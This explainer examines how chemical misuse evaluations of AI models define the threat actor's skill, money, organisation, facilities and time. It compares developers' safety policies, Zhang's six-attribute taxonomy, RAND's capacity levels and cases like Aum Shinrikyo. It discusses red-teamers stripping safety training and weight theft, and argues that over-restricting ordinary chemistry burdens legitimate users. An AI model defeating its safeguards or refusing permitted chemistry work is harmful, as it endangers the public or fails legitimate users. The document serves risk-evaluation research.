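# Setting the Threat-Actor Resource Baseline in Chemical Misuse Evaluations of AI Models

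## What a resource baseline is and why chemical evaluations need one

Many AI developers run chemical misuse evaluations before releasing a new model, to test whether it could help someone make or use a chemical weapon. Evaluators cannot test a model against every possible user, so they have to assume a particular threat actor, meaning a person, group or state that might misuse the model. The resource baseline is the skill, money, time, facilities and organisation they assume this actor has before using the model. The choice of baseline can largely determine the evaluation's result.

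Suppose a user describes a harmless laboratory procedure that keeps failing, and the model correctly explains the likely cause. A novice, who has a basic technical education but no specialist training, will find nearly everything in the answer new, and it may replace weeks of reading. But the novice may still lack the practical skill and workplace to act on it, and has no good way to tell a correct explanation from a confident wrong one. An expert-backed team, meaning a non-state group with some money and at least one trained specialist, learns less, because its specialist might have found the fault within a day or two. But the team can use more of the answer, because it has somewhere to work and someone who can apply the advice. A state programme, with dedicated facilities, staff and long-term funding, gains almost nothing, because someone on its staff already knows the cause.

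A grader who looked only at the text would give the answer a single score, even though its usefulness differs for each of the three.

Published verdicts on real models show a similar split. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the protections it reserves for models it treats as having "CB-1" capabilities, the lower of its two chemical and biological levels. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a forum post from September 2026, describes both levels for a stronger model. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, but concluded that it could not replace the specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need. The reviewers agreed. The two levels differ in task as well as actor, since the lower concerns known weapons and the higher concerns novel ones, so the comparison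 does not isolate the effect of the actor's resources.

### Uplift and the two baselines

Uplift is the increase in what an actor can do with the model over what the same actor could do without it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse as the marginal gain attributable to the model "relative to public tools alone". They argue that nobody can measure it without first specifying both the actor population and the information that the actor could already reach. In symbols:

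U(a, b) = P(success | a, b, model) − P(success | a, b)

Here *a* is the resource baseline, which describes who the actor is. The comparison baseline, *b*, is the set of tools the actor could use without the model under test, such as web search or older and open models.

Invented figures show how much the result depends on *a*. Say a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and an expert-backed team's from 10% to 12%. The novice gains more as a ratio (tenfold, against 1.2 times), but the team gains about 22 times as much in percentage points. If a hundred novices make the attempt for every such team, their combined gain exceeds the team's. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI developers, accordingly lists the number of potential actors and their likelihood of pursuing harmful goals among the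 variables that turn a measured uplift into an estimate of risk.

Writers on evaluation use "uplift" in different senses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes three. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, count any improvement in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses the term for bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next, so a finding of "no uplift" in that sense does not show whether AI access helps people perform a task.

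The choice of *b* can matter as much as the choice of *a*. Gupta and colleagues gave their comparison group a conventional search engine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares Beam with a similar open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and rates Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability as immaterial by comparison. This is a defensible way to measure what one release adds, but it means that two equally dangerous models, compared with each other, both show zero uplift, and that a long series of releases can each add little while the total help available keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) discusses this as a problem of shifting goalposts. Some developers avoid it by fixing the comparison at the tools of a given year, but that baseline becomes less accurate as the tools actors can obtain change.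 The Forum leaves open which approach to use. Its brief concerns biology, but the same reasoning applies to chemical weapons.

The two baselines also interact. A model may be no better than the internet for a trained chemist, who can search the literature and judge the results, but better for a novice with the same internet access. An evaluation that names the comparison tools but describes the user only vaguely therefore leaves the comparison incomplete.

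Both baselines feed into the capability threshold, the level of model capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Thresholds usually name a kind of help and, with varying precision, an actor. To release a model without those safeguards, a developer wants a rule-out, a finding that the model is below the threshold. This is harder to establish than a failure to show that the model is above it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is partly because results depend on the actor tested. If novices fail at a task with a model's help, their failure is evidence about novices, but a team with a specialist might have succeeded.

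Developers sometimes reason from expertise instead. They infer that an important obstacle remains if a novice with the model still performs well below expert level on key technical tasks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this inference assumes risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level, which is a judgement about how much skill an attack requires.

### Three kinds of evaluation and the actors they assume

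Evaluators rely on automated tests, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. Zhang observes that each method involves its own assumptions about the threat actor, and that evaluators often leave them unstated.

An automated test gives the model questions or tasks and scores the output. A common one for chemistry is the chemical part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports model scores of up to 79.4% on it, against 43.3% for human experts. Even a small model from that period, Qwen-2.5-7b-instruct, reached 53.7%. But the expert figure comes from two specialists who answered without external resources, a restriction no real actor faces. The most likely explanation for the small model's higher score is that the test rewards recall of information that a library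 or search engine also supplies.

A multiple-choice test involves no user, so treating a high score as a sign of danger assumes an actor who already knows what to ask, can recognise a good answer, and has everything needed except the knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores between 58.6% and 78.2% for the models it compares on chemical questions, where random guessing would score 25%, but includes the caveat that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate operational capability. The scoring rule can also imply an assumption about resources. Some automated tests count a task as solved if any one of a hundred attempts succeeds, others if any one of five does, and Zhang asks which better matches the time and money an actor could sustain.

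In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary and try to get dangerous help from the model. This comes closer to real use because the conversation can go back and forth, but it most directly represents an actor with a specialist's knowledge. An expert asks sharper questions than a novice would and catches mistakes that would mislead one, so the exercise can overstate how much help a novice would get. It can also understate it, since an expert may dismiss an explanation as obvious when a novice could not have found it elsewhere. Small panels make this worse because one person's idea of the adversary can strongly affect the result. According to the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, only three experts gave feedback on the model's usefulness for chemical weapons.

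Red-teamers also have to decide how much effort to put into defeating a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching that effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve. A sophisticated group might remove a model's safety training, while a less sophisticated one would depend on techniques already in circulation. Realistic testing therefore differs by actor, which is why Zhang calls realism an actor-relative property.

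A human uplift trial measures the difference in the formula above. Researchers give one group the model and another only the comparison tools, then compare how well the groups do. The participants' education and experience become part of the resource baseline whether or not the researchers intended it. For chemistry, Gupta and colleagues made this choice explicit by requiring participants to have taken at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but not to have finished a chemistry degree. Elsewhere, convenience seems to play a larger part. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expects most such studies to recruit college students, who are likely to be motivated and already familiar with AI.

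The same paper suggests a rule of thumb that ties the size of a trial to the threat actor's persistence. The number of participants using the model should be about the inverse of the probability that the actor would give up on the AI system after a failed attempt. If that probability is one in twenty, the trial needs roughly twenty people with the model. The rule comes from biology and the paper offers it tentatively, but it shows how an assumption about the threat actor can determine the size of a trial.

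Trial organisers also supply things that a real actor would have to find. They set the goal and, in laboratory studies, provide the room and the materials. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a limit of the method because it removes obstacles that a malicious actor would face. Written exercises, by contrast, leave resources out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon, and acknowledges that such exercises don't account for access to materials, the actor's persistence or tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that studying weapons work directly could breach national security laws or the Chemical Weapons Convention, so researchers often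 substitute harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

### How chemical misuse differs from biological misuse

Developers have built much of this framework with biology in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that chemical evaluations have received less attention than biological ones. Anthropic says it prioritizes biology because an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, unlike weapons with more local effects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about engineered pathogens, which self-replicate and can spread worldwide.

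A chemical agent does not reproduce, so the harm from an attack is limited by the quantity released and depends on how much of it reaches people. In biology, a small amount of material might in principle be enough, so it is reasonable to worry most about a lone actor's knowledge and laboratory skill. In chemistry, an actor who has the necessary knowledge must still obtain materials, produce enough of the agent, deliver it, and keep a growing effort secret. Having more people and money affects all of these tasks.

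The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Responding to Chemical Attacks* reports that the group spent an estimated $30 million on chemical weapons research and had many scientists among its members, yet killed nineteen people with nerve agent, because it had trouble producing the agent and using it to cause mass casualties. One case cannot set a baseline, but this one shows that a group with money and trained staff may still fall short of what it intends.

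The importance of scale depends on the harm evaluators want to prevent. Gupta and colleagues tested scenarios aimed at a hundred or more casualties, where quantity and organisation matter a great deal. Evaluators who also counted attacks on a handful of people would have to take smaller and poorer actors more seriously, so evaluators need to state the assumed harm alongside the assumed actor.

For these reasons, a baseline borrowed from biology can mislead. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members and outside specialists fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors making biological weapons, and thresholds of this sort most readily describe skill. A chemical baseline has to be at least as definite about money, facilities and the number of people involved as it is about skill. Anthropic also argues that progress in biotechnology has lowered some material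 barriers, but this argument concerns only biology and is no reason to assume that the chemical barriers have fallen too. Chemical evaluations may also need to study groups as well as individuals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* distinguishes uplift to an individual from uplift to a group or institution, and if chemical attacks depend on organisation, trials of people working alone will miss part of what a model could contribute.

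### Two ways to get the actor wrong

One error is to assume that only states can succeed. Aum Shinrikyo, a non-state group, killed people even though it fell far short of its aims. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of language models in chemistry, discusses an AI system that proposed toxic molecules and says that making them is "far beyond the capabilities of most non-state actors". That may well be right, but it allows for exceptions, including the expert-backed team. An evaluator who ignores that team and measures a model only against a state programme will find little uplift from almost any model, because such a programme can already do most of what the model could help with. The model might therefore pass even though it would help a smaller group considerably.

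The opposite error is to assume that anyone who gets a correct answer about a hazardous subject also has the materials, workplace and means of delivery to act on it. A developer who assumes this will restrict a great deal of ordinary chemistry, including questions from toxicologists, process-safety engineers and students who need to handle dangerous substances safely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this problem in biology, where capabilities open to misuse also serve medical research, and chemistry has the same overlap. The restrictions may also prevent little harm if novices lack the equipment for large-scale production or delivery, since they would fail even with the explanation.

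Developers have a reason to lean towards the second error. The Frontier Model Forum points out that missing a harmful capability is worse than running additional tests. This is a sound argument for testing a model against many kinds of actor, but a weaker one for restricting the model, because restrictions burden every legitimate user for as long as the model is in service.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make people with existing expertise more efficient or let novices do things they could not do before. Some of the experts it cites hold that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still hinder novices. A chemical evaluation that recruits only novices can test that claim, but it cannot show how much the same model would help a trained chemist with a budget and two assistants.

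## How safety policies describe threat actors, and how to describe them measurably

Most large AI developers publish a safety policy containing capability thresholds, and evaluators deciding which threat actor to assume usually look there first. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the policies of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. A few descriptions are detailed enough for a recruiter to find a matching person. Others are little more than a word such as "expert" or "terrorists", and some developers, including Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, describe no actor for chemical or biological weapons.

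### The actors in developers' policies

The table below quotes the policies of six developers. The Anthropic entries come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026. The others are Zhang's quotations from April, and some of the policies may have been reworded since. Anthropic rewrote one of its thresholds five weeks after Zhang's cut-off date.

| Developer and policy date | Less capable actor | More capable actor | What the wording describes |
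|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | "a well-resourced team" | Education; for the team, also money |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "an expert" | Education and expertise |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | None quoted | Resources |
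| Meta, April 2026 | "low and moderate skill actors" | "A well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | Skill, resources, group or individual |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | A "medium-skilled" actor, for example one with "STEM education" | "an existing expert (PhD level education in related fields)" | Education |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | None quoted | Expertise |

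The same person can fall into different categories under these definitions. A chemistry graduate has a "basic" technical background in Anthropic's terms and is probably "medium-skilled" in Microsoft's. Gupta and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, turned "non-subject matter expert" into recruitment rules for their uplift study, and those rules would have excluded the graduate as too qualified. Three companies could therefore each report results for less skilled users of the same model, yet have studied different populations.

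Google DeepMind's policy also describes the actor's resources, while the policies of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon describe the actor's knowledge. A chemistry professor with little money is "low resourced" but an expert, and a wealthy amateur has resources but little expertise. A policy that mentions only resources or only knowledge does not clearly cover either person.

Anthropic goes furthest in defining its more capable actor, mostly in footnotes. A model crosses its upper threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. One example of such a team in the footnotes is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. The footnotes also define "small number" as, for example, hundreds, and "otherwise"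 as in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This gives an evaluator part of a resource baseline and a dated comparison baseline, but the example omits the team's size, how long it works and what facilities it controls.

Another footnote limits the threshold to weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. That is a very high bar for a chemical weapon, which cannot spread from person to person. So although this threshold formally covers both fields, the lower threshold, for known weapons, probably matters more to a chemical evaluation.

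Anthropic has also changed the threat actor it assumes. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs". Zhang quotes the April 2026 version as referring to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The following month Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold again, saying it wanted "to better track the threat model of concern", and the current text refers to a well-resourced team. In fourteen months the assumed actor changed from a government programme to a team that need not have government backing. A rule-out under one of these wordings does not automatically hold under another, because the evidence may concern a different actor.

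### The terms developers leave undefined

"Well-resourced" is the most conspicuous of these terms. Anthropic gives an example of it in one threshold, but the same policy also calls for safeguards that hold against "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" without giving one. The second use seems to cover stronger opponents, because Anthropic ties the required security to the most capable plausible actors outside any credible governance regime. Meta's policy uses "well-resourced" and "extensive resources", and Zhang found that developers who use such labels generally don't explain them. Google DeepMind's "low to medium resourced" is also unclear, because an evaluator can't tell whether medium ends at $50,000 or $5 million.

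Skill terms are only a little clearer. Microsoft ties "expert" to a doctorate in a related field. OpenAI defines "novice", but the passages Zhang quotes include no definition of "expert". A doctorate is easy to check, but it is a rough guide to practical laboratory skill, since a theoretical chemist may have one and never have run a reaction.

The fullest description Zhang found concerns cyberattacks. Magic, a company that builds coding models, described a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. This description specifies education, time and budget, and a chemical threshold could specify the same three things.

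The omission matters because several of these developers also promise to account for the practical limits actors face. Meta says it considers monetary costs and access to restricted materials and laboratory facilities. Microsoft says the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's capability should reflect the resources available to actors. An outsider can't check either promise without knowing what resources the company assumed. According to Zhang, developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no descriptions of threat actors, although they cannot withdraw a model or monitor its use after release.

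Governments have done little to settle the definitions. Zhang notes that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require developers to document and disclose how they manage risk, and that governments have largely gone no further than requiring transparency. Gupta and colleagues cite guidance on dual-use models from NIST, the US standards institute, for the principle that evaluations should mimic the expected context of use. Evaluators applying this principle still have to decide which users to expect.

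Gupta and colleagues make the term "non-expert" measurable by setting a maximum level of education for each type of weapon and, for all but nuclear weapons, a minimum. For chemical weapons, the maximum is an unfinished degree or equivalent professional or recreational experience. For biological weapons, they don't count courses in anatomy, nutrition and ecology, because counting them would have admitted people with no relevant training. For nuclear weapons, they allow at most two relevant courses. "Non-expert" therefore means something different in each field, so a result for non-experts in one is not directly comparable with a result in another.

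These rules cover only knowledge. The study specified the rest of the actor through resource constraints and a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and motives. Participants were actually ignorant of chemistry but had to imagine the actor's money and commitment, which is unavoidable in a study of this kind. The results are therefore probably better evidence about knowledge than about any other part of the baseline.

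### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang proposes that evaluators describe every threat actor by the same six attributes before they start testing. The argument for a shared scheme draws on a study of corporate sustainability ratings, in which six major agencies' scores differed (correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71), partly because the agencies had chosen different things to rate. Similarly, two AI developers with different threat actors in mind measure the increase a model causes against different starting points. Under Zhang's proposal, developers could still choose different actors, but their differences would be visible.

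Zhang took the attributes from four sources: RAND's study of how attackers might steal model weights, a second RAND report, on AI agents in biology, a 2001 analysis of how to deter weapons of mass destruction, and a framework from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides cyberattacks into stages. Each attribute has four or five tiers, from least to most capable.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
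|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI (S) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Runs and controls own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Alters model weights | Extends what the field thinks possible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None relevant | Knows concepts, can follow protocols | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Works and troubleshoots independently | Intuitive mastery |
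| Organisational capacity (C) | One person, or two to four sharing all tasks | About 4–12 people, informal leadership | 12–30 people, defined roles | 30–100 people, central command | 100 or more, with institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Access to restricted facilities | Own purpose-built facilities | Large, sustained facilities | No fifth tier |
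| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under 24 hours | 1 day–1 week | 1 week–1 month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

Zhang uses "technical sophistication" to mean skill with AI models and treats knowledge of the weapon separately. The tiers are based on a scale that computer-security analysts use to describe attackers. They help evaluators decide how hard to attack a model's safeguards, from prompts alone for the lowest tier to retraining for the fourth. Zhang recommends recording this choice in advance, so that the testing effort depends on the assumed actor rather than on how much time the team had.

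The knowledge tiers are based on a theory of how people acquire skill and a theory of tacit knowledge. Zhang also draws on Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work on weapons programmes, which separates novices, sub-experts and experts. A sub-expert knows the discipline and has advanced theoretical knowledge, but has no practical experience of weapons development. This category is useful in chemistry because many people with doctorates would belong to it, and calling them experts in a policy may overstate their skills. Zhang suggests that evaluators account for an actor's existing knowledge by giving the model some of the preparatory steps, so that it does not fail at something the actor could have done alone.

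For organisation, Zhang uses Joshua Kilberg's typology of terrorist groups, which Kilberg applied to 254 cases between 1970 and 2007. Each tier adds one feature to the tier below: leadership, then specialised roles, then central command, then an institutional memory that survives the loss of individual members. The highest tier has no counterpart in the terrorism literature Zhang used.

The infrastructure tiers mark changes in access, control and scale. A graduate student may have access to a laboratory that the university can withdraw, whereas a group that owns its workplace controls it. Zhang treats infrastructure as what an actor already has and finance as what the actor could still acquire, including AI use. The UK AI Security Institute found that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when evaluators pay for more computation, and Zhang concludes that tests run on small budgets have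 underestimated what an attacker with money to spend could get from a model. The Institute's finding may not hold for chemical tasks.

### The evidence for the money and time boundaries

To set the tiers for money and time, Zhang looked at how much past attackers had spent and how long they had planned. The tiers for the other four attributes are based mainly on theory.

The main financial source is Emilie Oftedal's study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Nearly all of them cost under $50,000, so the evidence is reasonable for the two lowest tiers. For the higher tiers, Zhang relies on individual cases. The September 11 attacks, at roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, fall into the tier that ends at $1 million. Ransomware campaigns by the criminal group Conti illustrate the tier from $1 million to $10 million, and Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons programme illustrates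 the highest tier, which Zhang describes as preliminary. Zhang checked each tier against current prices for computing, hacking tools and laboratory space, but prices show only what a sum could buy, not which budgets are most common among actual groups.

Zhang defines financial capacity as the capital available to an actor, but these cases show what attackers spent. A group that spent $5,000 may have had $200,000 and seen no need to spend more. Most of the plots also involved conventional attacks, which can be cheap, so their cost is weak evidence of what people attempting a chemical weapon would raise.

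For time, Zhang uses the American Terrorism Study, which covers 1980 to 2016. Only 272 of its 1,360 cases had usable data on planning time. About 5% of those took less than a day to plan, a fifth took ten days or less, and 98% took three years or less. Zhang divides these cases into quartiles by planning time: up to 20 days, 21 to 95 days, 96 to 285 days, and 286 days or more.

Zhang gives the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of cases, as 20 to about 95 days, but by Zhang's own quartiles it should be 20 to 285 days, with a median of 95. An evaluator who used the shorter range would seriously underestimate how long many attackers prepare.

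The tier boundaries do not follow the quartiles either. Three of the five tiers cover the first month, which accounts for somewhat more than a quarter of the cases. A single tier covers everything beyond six months, where between a quarter and a half of the cases must fall. Zhang added the short tiers partly because AI might shorten the time an attack takes, and partly because of data on computer intrusions, which show that the median intruder in 2025 spent 14 days inside a network before detection. That figure measures how long intruders stay hidden after getting in, so it provides little evidence about planning, as Zhang acknowledges, and none about chemistry.

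The long end of the time scale matters most for chemical misuse. A group that works for seven months and a programme that runs for seven years are both rated T5, though the programme has far more time to train staff and recover from failures. Zhang designed the scheme so that others can insert tiers, and a chemical evaluation would have good reason to split T5.

### Three actors as rows, and what "state-level" combines

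The table below applies the scheme to the three actors from the start of this reference, with one row for each. The ranges are one plausible reading of each label, and another evaluator might choose differently.

| Actor | AI skill | Knowledge | Organisation | Infrastructure | Finance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | S1 | P2 | C1 | I1 | F1–F2 | T3–T4 |
| Expert-backed team | S2–S3 | P4 | C2 | I2–I3 | F3–F4 | T4–T5 |
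| State programme | S2–S4 | P5 | C5 | I4 | F5 | T5 |

The labels fill few of the cells. "Novice" sets only the knowledge tier, since someone who knows little chemistry could still have plenty of money, a year to spare and a talent for running AI models. The evaluator has to assume and defend every other entry in the row. "Expert-backed team" implies a specialist and some money, but the evaluator still has to decide whether to rate the team's knowledge by its best member or by the people who do most of the work. Anthropic's well-resourced team, with its millions of dollars and recent PhDs, translates into F4 and P3 or P4, with the other four cells empty.

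The term "state programme" determines more of an actor's resources. Dedicated facilities, permanent staff and long-term funding place it at or near the top for infrastructure, organisation and time. The term does not determine AI skill, because a government laboratory could employ excellent chemists but nobody who knows how to retrain a language model. Secrecy rules might also keep the chemists from using a commercial model at all.

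The resources in the bottom row don't always come together, though people often use "state-level" as shorthand for all of them. Zhang similarly describes the top financial tier, F5, as reflecting "nation-state and near-state-level capabilities", but the tier's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a religious group whose programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars by Zhang's estimate. So a wealthy non-state group can reach F5. A government programme could also have less money than some private groups could raise, as Anthropic's former phrase "moderately resourced state programs" suggests.

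A group with money may still lack other resources. It can rent or build a workplace fairly quickly, but institutional memory takes years to form. A private group also lacks the protection from the authorities that a state programme of the same size has in its own country, and its risk of discovery grows as it buys more and recruits more people. Gupta and colleagues included this risk in their grading by asking operational specialists how likely security forces would be to stop each phase of a plan. Zhang's six attributes don't cover it, so a state programme and a private group with identical rows could have very different chances of success.

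The shorthand can lead evaluators to the wrong verdict. Suppose they decide that a model gives no meaningful help to "state-level" actors, because states already employ the specialists the model might replace. If they count anyone with over $10 million as state-level, they apply the same verdict to a group with plenty of money but no good chemist, which Zhang's scheme can distinguish from a state with a row such as S3, P2, C4, I3, F5, T5. A model that could replace a specialist would help that group more than almost any other. Anthropic's current upper threshold is aimed at a similar actor, one with money but without rare expertise.

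Zhang's own worked example, by contrast, is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has almost no money, and can use a university laboratory. Because this researcher already has most of the facts, Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps with planning, using participants with doctoral training. A chemist in the same position would be equally hard to describe as either a novice or a well-resourced actor.

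### Weaknesses of the scheme

The scheme is a master's capstone project from Tsinghua University, and nobody has yet validated it in use. Zhang, who designed it, assessed it against thirteen published criteria for a good taxonomy and concluded that it met them. A stronger test would have several people independently assign tiers to the same actors and compare the results.

Zhang's examples suggest that such a test would show disagreement. The graduate researcher has minimal experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces, which matches S1, but Zhang assigns S2, the tier for people who run their own models. In a second example, a small criminal group rents its infrastructure and has "intermediate" fluency with AI. Zhang assigns it I3, the tier for infrastructure that an actor owns and controls, and S3, although S2 is the tier called Intermediate. If Zhang, who wrote the tiers, misapplies them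 or departs from them for unstated reasons, other users will probably assign tiers less consistently.

A deeper problem is that Zhang treats the attributes as independent, so a tier on one never restricts the tier on another. This permits 12,500 combinations, including a lone individual who runs large, sustained facilities. The assumption is mostly harmless for describing actors, because evaluators can ignore implausible combinations, but it can distort estimates of how common a kind of actor is. Suppose one group in ten has over $1 million and one in ten has a skilled chemist. If the two were unrelated, one group in a hundred would have both. But money helps a group recruit. If half of the rich groups have a chemist, the figure is one in twenty, five times as high. Multiplying separate estimates for each attribute would therefore badly undercount expert-backed teams.

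The scheme also does not account for how one resource can substitute for another. A group without a laboratory might pay for one, and a group without a specialist might hire one or spend an extra year learning. Money buys equipment more readily than tacit knowledge, and a group that needs to stay secret cannot openly advertise for a chemist. Substitution matters when evaluating an AI model because the evaluator wants to know how much missing expertise the model can replace.

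Without exchange rates, many actors cannot be ranked. If a profile is a list of six tier numbers, actor *x* is clearly at least as capable as actor *y* only when

xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every attribute *i*.

Neither the graduate researcher, at (2, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4), nor the rich group without a chemist, at (3, 2, 4, 3, 5, 5), passes this test against the other, because the researcher knows more and the group has more of everything else. Adding up the tiers would give the researcher 13 and the group 22, but that sum treats the step from $900 to $1,100 as equal to the step from following a protocol to planning one's own approach. Zhang avoids such totals and says that the combination is what counts. Without totals, however, a finding about one actor often implies nothing about another.

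Even with a clear ranking of actors, evaluators could not test one and infer the results for the rest, because a more capable actor may gain less from the model. They can still use the scheme to identify which actors an evaluation has not tested.

### RAND's five capacity levels

RAND took a simpler approach in a 2024 study of how to protect model weights from theft. As Zhang summarises it, the study sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity:

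1. amateurs
2. professionals who take an opportunity when they see one
3. criminal hacking groups and insiders
4. institutions with leading cyber skills, working at their routine level of effort
5. the very best of those institutions, when a target is among their highest priorities

RAND considers staff numbers, expertise, infrastructure, money and time, much as Zhang does, but combines them into a single level. Its second level, for example, covers one person with good information-security skills, personal equipment, up to $10,000 and a few weeks. In Zhang's terms, this is roughly C1, I1, F2 and T3, with expertise in hacking.

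A single scale suits RAND's purpose because a company guarding its model weights has to decide how strong its defences should be, and its engineers can work to a target such as "secure against level three". The levels are also more concrete than most developers' descriptions of threat actors, because at least some specify a headcount, a budget and a time frame.

But the levels describe the ability to break into computers, which may be unrelated to the ability to make chemical weapons. A ransomware gang at level three may not include anyone who has studied chemistry, while a trained chemist with a private laboratory could be an amateur at hacking. The budgets don't transfer either, since $10,000 goes further for somebody who needs only a laptop than for somebody who needs materials and a workplace.

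Some developers use RAND's scales in their chemical and biological policies, which is reasonable for measuring security. Google DeepMind argues that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat at the level of RAND's third group. That is probably true of thefts by those actors themselves. The argument is less reassuring if a more capable group steals the weights and posts them online, because a novice could then download a model they could not have stolen. A developer therefore needs to define one threat actor for theft and another for misuse, and state the resources of each.

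## What past chemical weapons programmes and plots required

Much of the evidence on whether an actor needs a state's resources to make and use a chemical weapon comes from history. Analysts choose comparable cases, record what each actor had and achieved, and ask which missing resource stopped those that failed. A single case can show that a resource is not necessary, if an actor succeeded without it, or not sufficient, if an actor failed despite having it.

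Failed programmes and plots are therefore as useful to study as successful ones. If every successful group employed a trained chemist, having one may look like the deciding factor, but if every failed group employed one too, something else must explain the difference. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), a summary of databases kept at the University of Maryland, suggests that failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do.

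Analysts also need to know why a plot failed. If a group gives up because it cannot make the agent, its failure is evidence about knowledge, skill or materials. If police arrest the members first, analysts learn about the group's secrecy but not whether it could have made the weapon.

The resource baseline can depend on which past cases an analyst chooses. Binder reports that twelve individuals acting alone each killed at least five people with chemical, biological or similar materials, 203 people in all. All twelve had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Terrorism databases mostly exclude such people. An analyst worried about attacks with five deaths would include them and conclude that a lone person without advanced training is sometimes enough. One worried about hundreds of deaths would look at much larger efforts, of which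 there are very few. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the group a key data point for bioterrorism because analysts have so few cases, and the same is true of large non-state chemical programmes.

### Aum Shinrikyo, the Islamic State and Iraq

The table compares the two best-known non-state programmes with one state programme.

| | Aum Shinrikyo | Islamic State | Iraq from 1981 |
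|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Estimates of $30 million and, in 2026 dollars, $69 million | Over $1 million a month for all weapons manufacture | Public funds, as a top wartime priority |
| Staff | Many scientists among its members | Hundreds in the chemical programme | A state military industry |
| Duration | Early 1990s to March 1995 | At most June 2014 to December 2017 | June 1981 to 1991 |
| Freedom from interference | No police raid on its main compound until after the Tokyo attack | Its own territory, but at war | Its own country, with no UN chemical inspection until June 1991 |
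| Outcome | 13 killed and more than 5,500 injured in Tokyo | At least 13 attacks, one of which injured thousands | About 101,000 chemical munitions used in combat |

The Tokyo figures come from Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* and cover only the March 1995 attack on the underground. The Council on Foreign Relations' total of nineteen deaths appears to include the group's other attacks. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), written for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, is the most detailed public study. It concentrates on the difficulties the group ran into and draws on interviews with senior members, some in prison or on death row. Few studies of secret weapons programmes have had such access, although people recalling their own crimes years later may misremember them or play down their part.

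Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, treated training as a condition of Aum's chemical work. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Global Security Newswire, 2011) quotes him as saying that the work is familiar to people who are "appropriately trained". How far written instructions can replace such training is disputed, but Aum provides little evidence about novices because it was a rich team backed by experts.

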